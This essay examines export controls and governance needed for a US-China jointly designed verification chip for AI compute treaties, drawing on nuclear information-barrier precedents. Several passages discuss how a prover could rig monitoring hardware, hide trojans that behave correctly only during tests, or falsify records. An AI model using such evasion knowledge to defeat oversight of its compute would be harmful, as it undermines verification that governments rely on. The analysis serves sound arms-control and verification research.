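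Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, reports that the draft restricts design technology for processors and two kinds of memory. The criteria include manufacturing at 14 nm or below, the ability to do floating-point arithmetic, and advanced packaging, but the article is unclear on whether a design must meet several of these or only one. Rong considers the threshold fairly low and says the aim is to stop foreign companies from using joint ventures to acquire Chinese designs.

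Earl Grey seems to meet none of them. Its processor has no floating-point unit, and it does not need a 14 nm process or advanced packaging. A fast monitoring processor based on XiangShan would have floating-point circuits, so Chinese engineers might need a licence to share unpublished changes to it.

The draft excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The exclusion does not clearly cover a first release. In a Q&A published with the announcement, the commerce ministry says that companies making AI technology open source would get an automatic licence, usually as soon as they apply. Under the American rules, publishing technology normally needs no licence.

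The same automatic treatment would apply to manufacturing a Chinese chip design abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards, all of which matter for a joint chip. The ministry also says the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies. As written, the draft is therefore quite favourable to a shared chip, although officials would still decide what counts as open source or joint research.

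Public comments closed on 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, Chinese exporters must register before transferring ownership of any of the 40 technologies abroad, licensing them for use abroad or letting a foreign owner take control of them. Registration requires the recipient's name, the intended use and the expected price, according to Announcement No. 48. OpenTitan's Apache licence requires every contributor to grant patent rights to users worldwide, so a Chinese company contributing listed technology might have to register first.

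### Five steps of a joint project

The table applies both sets of rules to a simple root of trust made with older transistors.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the design code | Free (§734.7 and §742.15(b)) | Free, or an automatic licence if the code contains listed AI technology |
| Hold a closed engineering meeting | Licence probably needed for unpublished encryption technology (§734.13 and entry 5E002) | Probably free; automatic licence possible for joint research on listed technology |
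| Share a foundry's process design kit | Probably free for an older process (note to entry 3E001); licence for recipients on the Entity List (§744.11) | Probably free for an older process |
| Make the chip at a Chinese foundry | Licence for SMIC (§744.11); close to barred in a building that makes advanced chips (§744.23) | No export if a Chinese team supplies the layout |
| Ship the finished chips | Often allowed after a government classification (§740.17); licence for Entity List recipients and perhaps for government users | Outside the October draft, but older encryption controls may apply |

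If an American engineer explains to Chinese colleagues in a closed meeting how an unpublished masking circuit protects an encryption key, this is probably an export of encryption technology. License Exception ENC exempts many encryption products from individual licences, but it does not generally cover sending such technology to China. The team could avoid the problem by meeting in public, or by exchanging drafts that they all intend to publish.

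This would work for most of the design, but not for security flaws. Engineers normally keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, but both governments would need the details at once. Discussing the flaw privately might require a licence, which could take months. The project would therefore need a licence in advance for named engineers to discuss any flaw they found. Equipment built to extract keys from chips has its own control entry, 5A004, so setting up a joint testing laboratory may also require a licence.

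US export controls should allow an ordinary process design kit for 65 nm or 130 nm to be shared if no recipient is on the Entity List. Entry 3E001 covers technology for making controlled chips, but a note to it excludes process design kits unless their libraries include functions for controlled chips. Commercial secrecy is likely to be the bigger obstacle, since the foundry has to agree to release the kit. SkyWater's open 130 nm kit would avoid both problems.

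Sending an American chip layout to the Chinese foundry SMIC requires a licence, even for a simple microcontroller. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it said it would decide case by case on licences for items not specific to chips of 10 nm or smaller. A licence for a 65 nm security chip is therefore possible in principle. The building also matters, because Section 744.23 restricts supplies for any chip production in a building where a Chinese company makes advanced chips, and BIS normally refuses these licences. Section 744.6 separately restricts the help Americans may give such a factory, in some cases even with items the regulations do not otherwise cover.

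A Chinese team could avoid most of these restrictions by downloading OpenTitan, preparing its own layout and ordering the chips from SMIC. Chinese engineers would then be working in China with published American code. However, Americans could not readily help with the layout or supervise production without a licence. This makes joint observation, the main safeguard against tampering at the foundry, harder to arrange than manufacture by China alone.

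SMIC chips face a further obstacle in the United States. From December 2027, section 5949 of the 2023 defence authorisation act will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain them. The section also affects some of the agencies' contractors. A cloud company that serves the US government might refuse to install a verification chip made by SMIC for fear of losing contracts, unless Congress changed the law or the government granted a waiver.

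An American exporter of the finished chips would first have to decide whether they count as encryption products. The controls mainly concern keeping data secret, and they exclude functions that only sign data or prove identity. Earl Grey also has a programmable AES circuit, so it probably counts. BIS could classify it for export under License Exception ENC, usually after a 30-day wait. But the exception is stricter for products customised for government users, and a treaty chip might well be one. A chip that only hashed and signed records would be more likely to avoid encryption controls altogether, which is a reason to leave out functions the treaty does not need.

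Export controls also depend on who receives the chips. Even simple chips would need an Entity List licence if they were for a Huawei data centre, and chips for the Chinese military could fall under a separate rule, §744.21. If a manufacturer sealed a verification chip into the same package as a powerful accelerator, the controls on the accelerator would apply to the whole product.

Chips shipped from China to the United States would need Chinese approval instead. China's export controls on commercial cryptography have covered some security chips since 2021. The October draft's exclusion for finished products would not lift those controls, so American data centres could still depend on a Chinese licence for their chips.

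A larger, faster monitoring processor made at 14 nm or below could need the same export licence as an AI chip. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, requires foundries to presume that advanced logic chips need that licence unless the customer or the packaging company can show otherwise. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to confirm that the rule was still in force, according to the committee's August 2026 release. He worried that BIS's May 2025 decision not to enforce another rule had left this unclear. The uncertainty is a practical reason to build the root of trust separately at 28 nm or above, where the presumption does not apply.

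An arrangement with separate American and Chinese chips would avoid much of this, because each government would only have to export its own finished chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access could still restrict later audits if a Chinese team had to rerun AI work on American accelerators. The two governments would have to agree on whether the rule covers supervised work inside a sealed inspection area.

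### An exemption for verification hardware

American law already exempts equipment for some international inspections. Under §740.11, exporters can send many items to the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear safeguards without an individual licence. The same section covers the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check chemical plants under a treaty that both the United States and China have joined. BIS could add a similar paragraph for AI verification without a new law from Congress.

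The comparison has limits because those exemptions mainly serve an international body, whose inspectors use the equipment to check a state. A verification chip would stay in the prover's building for years, and the prover's engineers would help design it. An exemption for the chip would have to allow exports of technology to a rival state, which is a much bigger concession than letting inspectors carry their instruments across a border.

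The exemption could still be narrow. It might identify the permitted design by its digital fingerprint, name the foundry and the data centres, and cover discussions among a fixed list of engineers. It would have to override the Entity List for those purposes, since excluding SMIC and Huawei might leave out the chosen foundry or some of the largest data centres. It should also cover repairs and firmware, or a change in export policy could stop Americans from sharing the fix for a flaw.

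Critics could reasonably ask whether China would use the project to get around other controls. A small root of trust seems to pose little risk to the American lead in AI, since its design contains almost nothing useful for building a fast accelerator. The risk to military secrets is harder to judge. The best methods for resisting physical attack also protect keys in weapons and communications equipment, and American agencies may not want to teach them to Chinese engineers. Beijing may have the same concern about its own methods. The two sides could limit the project to defences that are already public, but the chip would then be easier for a prover's laboratory to attack.

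China would need to add a matching exemption to its cryptography controls and perhaps to the new catalogue. In its statement, the commerce ministry promised easier exports for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted. This suggests that Beijing is willing to make exceptions for diplomatic reasons. The two governments have somewhere to negotiate, because they set up a dialogue and an emergency channel on advanced AI in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

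If BIS creates an exemption by regulation, a later administration can remove it. Congress has also shown that it will intervene. Lawfare describes the AI OVERWATCH Act as its latest response to the administration's policy on chip exports. If either government withdrew its exemption while the chips were in service, engineers might be unable to discuss a new flaw or prepare the update that both governments must sign. The agreement should require each side to keep its exemption in force while the chips are in use, and to give enough notice before withdrawing it for engineers to finish any urgent repair.

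## Who would govern a joint design, and what precedents exist

Even if export rules let American and Chinese engineers work on one chip, the engineers would need a body to decide which version of the design is official, who may change it and what happens when someone finds a flaw. There is no known case of rival states governing a security chip together. The table lists the closest precedents.

| Case | Who took part | What they shared | How far it got |
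|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-V International | Companies from the United States, China and elsewhere | A written standard | Wide commercial use |
| OpenTitan and Caliptra | Mainly American, European and Taiwanese organisations | The digital design of a root of trust | OpenTitan is on sale in Chromebooks |
| AVNG, a plutonium detector | The United States and Russia, at first with the UN's nuclear agency | A specification and design; Russia built the machine | A demonstration in 2009 |
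| UK-Norway detector | Two allies | A design, with a prototype in each country | Laboratory tests |

### RISC-V International, lowRISC and the CHIPS Alliance

RISC-V International began as an American foundation and moved to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about disruption from trade disputes. The members that pay the highest fees get seats on the board, and the others elect representatives. Working groups draft each extension to the standard, freeze the text and publish it for comment. The board then votes on whether to ratify it. Alibaba, Huawei and Phytium have all had board seats, so Chinese companies vote on the standard alongside American ones.

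This works partly because a company that dislikes a new extension can usually leave it out of its chips. With a shared root of trust, a decision could change the circuits in both countries' data centres, and a government that lost a vote would have to install a chip it distrusted or leave the joint body. That body could copy RISC-V International's drafting process, but not its majority voting.

lowRISC and its partners govern an actual design. A steering committee sets OpenTitan's direction, and a technical committee rules on major proposals. Anyone can submit a change, but only committers, who are engineers with write access to the repository, can merge it. A Chinese engineer can therefore offer a fix, but no mainland Chinese organisation is among the partners that run the project. OpenTitan says its community resolves hundreds of proposed changes and issues every month, far more than two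 governments could examine together.

The CHIPS Alliance, which hosts Caliptra, is part of the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, according to RISC-V's *CHIPS Alliance Welcomes the Caliptra Open Source Root of Trust Project* (2022). The alliance has a board and a technical steering committee, and each project's maintainers manage its code.

Maintainers can lose their role for political reasons. In October 2024, the Linux kernel project, the foundation's best known, removed about a dozen Russian engineers from its list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. They could still read and copy the code but no longer had authority over any part of it. A joint chip project would need its own legal entity and a complete copy of the repository in each country. Basing the organisation in Switzerland would not be enough, because American participants must obey US law wherever it is based.

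### A plutonium detector designed by both sides

The United States and Russia faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they considered letting inspectors check plutonium from dismantled warheads. The radiation from a warhead part shows that it contains plutonium, but it can also reveal design secrets. Engineers therefore place an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The barrier uses electronics and procedures to reduce the measurement to a green or red light.

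The host, who owns the plutonium, worries that the machine will leak the full measurement, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes a researcher's warning that a host who builds the machine and controls the room can design one that "always gives you a green light". A prover and a verifier have much the same worries about a verification chip.

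From 1996 to 2002, the United States and Russia worked on verification equipment with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in the Trilateral Initiative. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains why it was hard to decide who should supply the equipment. If the IAEA did, the two countries would examine it by secret methods and might reject it without giving a reason or returning it. The working group concluded that all three parties would have to design, manufacture, test and repeatedly authenticate the equipment together. Authentication is the inspector's check that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has tampered with it.

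*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design that experts from all three parties had provisionally agreed on. The machine, called AVNG, would check whether the container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed threshold. Its computers would have no hard drives. They would keep programs in read-only memory and classified data in memory that goes blank without power. If anyone broke into the system during a classified measurement, a separate watchdog circuit would cut the power.

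AVNG had an open mode for unclassified plutonium, in which inspectors could see the full measurements, and a secure mode, in which they saw only the lights. The measuring equipment received no signal telling it which mode was on, so a rigged version could not give true readings in open mode and false ones in secure mode. Likewise, a verification chip's counting circuits should not be able to distinguish an inspector's test job from ordinary work, so that a trojan cannot stay hidden by behaving correctly only during tests.

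American engineers had already built two prototypes. They demonstrated the first at Los Alamos in June 1999 and the second the following summer. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the Russian delegation at the second demonstration chose a sample to be remeasured and was invited to examine the equipment up close.

Both prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when engineers had no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggest letting the host read error codes on a private display, through a one-way connection that would prevent tampering. A verification chip would have the same problem, because its production state disables debugging. The two governments would have to agree in advance which fault codes the chip could output and who could read them.

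### The test in Sarov

The Trilateral Initiative ended before the parties agreed to use the machine, but American and Russian scientists continued the work. *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019) reports that the United States paid for the final system and that VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it.

*AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), a paper with American and Russian authors, describes the demonstration in June 2009. The machine was in a secure area, while the American observers stayed in a conference room elsewhere on the site, connected by telephone. The Russian operators ran tests in front of a video camera each morning, and the Americans watched the recording each afternoon.

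To check that the recording was genuine, the observers telephoned at times they chose and asked the operators to smile and wave at the camera. Each day they also handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's video. They chose which plutonium sample the operators measured next. The samples were unclassified reference materials made and measured in Russia, and American analysts had checked the measurement data. Seals on the containers guarded against anyone swapping the samples.

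These procedures tested the machine's answers more than its electronics. The Americans knew the design well from years of joint meetings, but they were not in the room with the machine. They could have missed a hidden switch that an operator used only for a real warhead part. Thron and colleagues accept that such methods add layers of confidence but generally cannot provide certainty. Mayhew notes that the IAEA would still have to authenticate the machine before using it.

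*AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke 2010) concludes that adversaries can design a measurement system together, "though it requires a great deal of work". Luke, who worked at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, attributes much of the success to a narrow task and frequent contact, with two meetings a year in the early stages and monthly conference calls. But the project took much too long. The experts started work in December 1997, eleven and a half years before the demonstration. Budgets, policy decisions and staff turnover all contributed to the delay.

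Luke also observes that Russian and American experts arrived at similar information barriers, probably because they were protecting the same information. This is encouraging for a joint specification, but it also suggests that separate teams may make the same mistakes.

Another project from this period came closer to a shared processor. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, developed a "trusted processor" for information barriers, and the Russian laboratory VNIITF evaluated it. VNIITF then used what it had learned to develop its own (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007, *Trusted Processor*). A Chinese audit of OpenTitan might likewise lead to a Chinese replacement for the American design.

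### The UK-Norway detector

The United Kingdom and Norway began work on an information barrier in 2007. They agreed on one design and each built a prototype (Hoibraten, 2011), much as two foundries might make chips from the same published code. The device used standard commercial parts, including an 8-bit microcontroller, and the project published its software and circuit diagrams.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the engineers wrote the software twice to see which version was easier to authenticate. They used Ada, a high-level language, for one and assembly language, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions, for the other. In 2012 they tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present. They then improved its accuracy and tested it again in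 2014.

The device could identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments called it a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection. A mock inspection in December 2010, with Norwegians playing the inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site, showed one reason. For security reasons, their hosts would not give them plans of the building or discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors could not judge whether the host might fool the detector, and they left without a suitable inspection plan.

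In that exercise, the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to UK Government (2012). In random selection, inspectors typically choose one of several identical units for use and take another away to examine. Random sampling of verification chips works the same way, but the exercise suggests that sampling is not enough if inspectors know little about the building around the equipment.

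Britain and Norway are NATO allies and had little reason to expect sabotage from each other, yet they still did not produce a device ready for use. This suggests that politics was not the only obstacle.

### An Apple IIe as a trusted computer

Researchers at Hamburg and Princeton have tried much simpler electronics. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier they built around an Apple IIe home computer. Its 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip and worked out its entire circuit. Kütt and Glaser also argue that nobody making the chip decades ago would have planted a backdoor for a use that did not yet exist.

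Their machine compares the gamma radiation from an object with a template, a stored measurement of an object known to be genuine. It sorts the radiation into 12 broad energy bands and computes

χ<sup>2</sup> = Σ (M<sub>i</sub> − T<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / T<sub>i</sub>,

where M<sub>i</sub> is the count in band i for the object and T<sub>i</sub> is the count in the template. A low total means a match. The team took 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added. The scores clearly separated the two. At typical inspection count rates, a measurement would take two to three minutes.

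Kütt and Glaser did not test the machine on a warhead. They also left to future work how to check that a particular 6502 matches the known circuit, though they suggest using X-ray microscopy or proof of the chip's age. Inspectors would also have to examine the parts on the circuit boards the team added, including a commercial high-voltage module and a chip that digitises the detector's signal.

A processor this simple could do some of a verification chip's work, but it would be slow at producing modern signatures. At ten hashes a second, which is probably optimistic, an SLH-DSA signature would take more than two days because it requires two million hashes. The simplest hash-based scheme signs a message by revealing secret numbers. The processor would need to derive 256 numbers from a stored seed, at one hash each, which would take about 26 seconds and be fast enough for a monthly record.

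The bigger problem is keeping the seed secret. In a warhead inspection, the machine does not have to hide its data from the host, who already knows what it is measuring. But a verification chip has to hide its private key from the prover for years, in the prover's own building, and the 6502's large transistors would be easy to probe.

### Did three decades of nuclear work fail?

Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, uses this history to argue against shared chips. It says nuclear researchers tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and failed at anything beyond "extremely minimal ASICs" (very simple chips made for one task).

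Kütt and Glaser write that after thirty years nobody had demonstrated a viable information barrier, one that a host would allow near classified objects and whose result an inspector would trust. They say no arms control agreement had used such measurements on warheads because of a lack of trust in the hardware and software.

The exception for minimal chips is harder to support. Kütt and Glaser's table of earlier systems lists PC processors, microcontrollers and FPGAs but no custom single-purpose processor, so the papers do not show simple custom chips succeeding where complex ones failed. Even the 8-bit British and Norwegian device remained a research tool.

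None of these projects published a complete chip design, manufactured it and compared the silicon with the layout, so they were not failed attempts at the kind of chip an open root of trust would be. The best public test of such a comparison dates from 2023. Politics also cut the work short. Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have settled authentication with more time. That may be too hopeful, because the Americans and Russians had seven more years and still did not settle it. The projects are good evidence that a joint chip would take a long time and that governments might never use it, but weaker evidence that engineers could not make one.

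The nuclear work continues, and some of it is moving away from extreme simplicity. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, by Helguero and Hammon of Sandia, still calls mutual trust in the measuring system a major challenge. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*, by Brotz, Polack and colleagues, describes Sandia's work on a reprogrammable barrier made of modules. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control*, by Negus, Goss and colleagues (2024), aims to avoid the custom hardware and limited processing of earlier designs. A joint chip project could learn from this work, and nuclear inspectors might eventually use a well-audited open chip.

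### What a joint body would have to decide

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a "jointly governed technical secretariat" for an agreement on large AI training runs. It would receive records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. The same secretariat could oversee the verification chip's design. The United States and China might each appoint half of a small council, and staff from other countries could keep the archive and organise tests.

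The council would first have to freeze one version of the code. It would record that version's digital fingerprint and tie every audit to it, while the public project carried on. Earl Grey took nearly three years to get from frozen code to Chromebooks on sale. If a treaty chip took as long, the council would approve new hardware only every few years, though firmware could change more often.

Every change to the frozen release should need approval from a reviewer from each country, so that neither could merge code alone. If the two sides disagreed, the old release would stay in force. That default is safe when the dispute is over a new feature, but it could leave a security flaw unpatched, so the governments would need a fallback program signed in advance. The body should also define its terms in both languages, because ambiguous wording in the British exercise left the inspectors confused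 about what the storage building was for.

Disclosing security flaws would be the most sensitive task. Suppose a researcher in Munich discovers that a brief drop in voltage makes the chip accept unapproved firmware. If the US government learns of it a week before the Chinese government, American engineers could use that week to falsify records or attack Chinese chips. The secretariat should therefore tell both governments at the same time, give them a fixed period to prepare a fix, and then publish the flaw.

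Existing national rules would make it harder for the two countries to share flaws found in the chip. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days, and has restricted the sharing of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. The United States has a process that lets its agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use. The agreement would have to override both for the treaty chip. Even then, neither side could prove that the other was not hiding a flaw, so prizes for outside researchers would still matter.

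The council would also have to accredit laboratories. The United States belongs to the arrangement under which countries recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates, but China does not, so an existing certificate would not be enough. The secretariat could instead test each laboratory by giving it chips or layouts with known alterations and counting how many the laboratory finds. To show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of such alterations, a laboratory would have to find 59 out of 59.

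It is difficult to decide how much of this to publish. Daley recommends independent replication, disclosed funding and published uncertainty ranges, with sensitive methods shared only with a panel that both sides trust. But one reason the IAEA gives against sharing measuring equipment with plant operators is that safeguards may be easier to defeat if operators know exactly how the equipment performs. The laboratories could publish the minimum detection rate they had demonstrated without revealing which alterations they found hardest to detect.

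Someone must also decide what detection rate is good enough, and engineers cannot settle that alone. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk. Opponents of a joint chip could treat every conceivable trojan as proof that the agreement was unverifiable. If the council fixed the required detection rate before testing began, opponents would find it harder to keep raising the standard.

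OpenTitan's licence permits forks, separate versions that others develop from the same code, so the council could not prevent them. It would not need to, because a fork would matter only if someone tried to use it under the treaty, and the verifier would accept records only from chips on the joint list. The licence does not grant rights to the project's name, so the council could also reserve a name for approved chips.

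If a government withdrew, it would keep its copy of the code, test results and audit reports. The remaining governments could continue with the last joint release, but they would need new signing keys and a new rule for approving changes. The founding agreement should set out how to make both changes and what each side may do with masks and unused chips.

A lack of funding could also stop the work. Mayhew reports an unofficial estimate of $10 million a year for the Trilateral Initiative's inspections and equipment, but the parties never agreed on an official figure. The head of the IAEA said funding for such work had to be reliable and predictable. If both governments paid equal shares several years in advance, it would be harder for either to weaken the joint body by withholding money.

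### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

The current talks are much more modest. The incident channel that the US and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could carry an urgent warning about a flaw in a joint chip, but it has no engineers, laboratory or power to approve a design. The two governments also scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

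The dialogue may be fragile. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that rivalry over hardware, commerce and military uses leaves any AI safety discussion vulnerable to concerns about access and verification. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements are probably not possible yet. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two exchange some testing methods. He also says the United States should not use the dialogue to bargain over export controls. A joint chip would be hard to keep separate from those controls because both governments would have to grant it exemptions.

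Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues), a paper by American, Chinese and other authors published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, describes three complementary approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. A shared root of trust would presumably belong to the infrastructure approach. The paper also considers how to advance research on verification that both countries could trust. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, and researchers should involve public authorities and industry.

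People with experience of arms control disagree about how early joint work should start. Daley wants joint testing before negotiating positions harden. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods later used in the nuclear test ban treaty's verification system. Mayhew describes a trap in which engineers wait for political support, which is gone by the time they have a working system. Luke thinks countries should do much of the work separately until they have defined an agreement, because nobody can design a measuring system for every possible treaty. Norway and the United Kingdom also found that equipment designed without a particular treaty in mind may be hard to use.

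Each view is reasonable for a different part of the project. The counting program and the chip's connections depend on what a treaty limits, so the two governments should not settle them yet. Methods for checking silicon will be useful whatever the treaty says. An American and a Chinese laboratory could each buy simple chips with a public layout, examine the same set for hidden alterations and compare their results. Daley suggests starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises, and this exercise would not require either government to endorse a joint chip.
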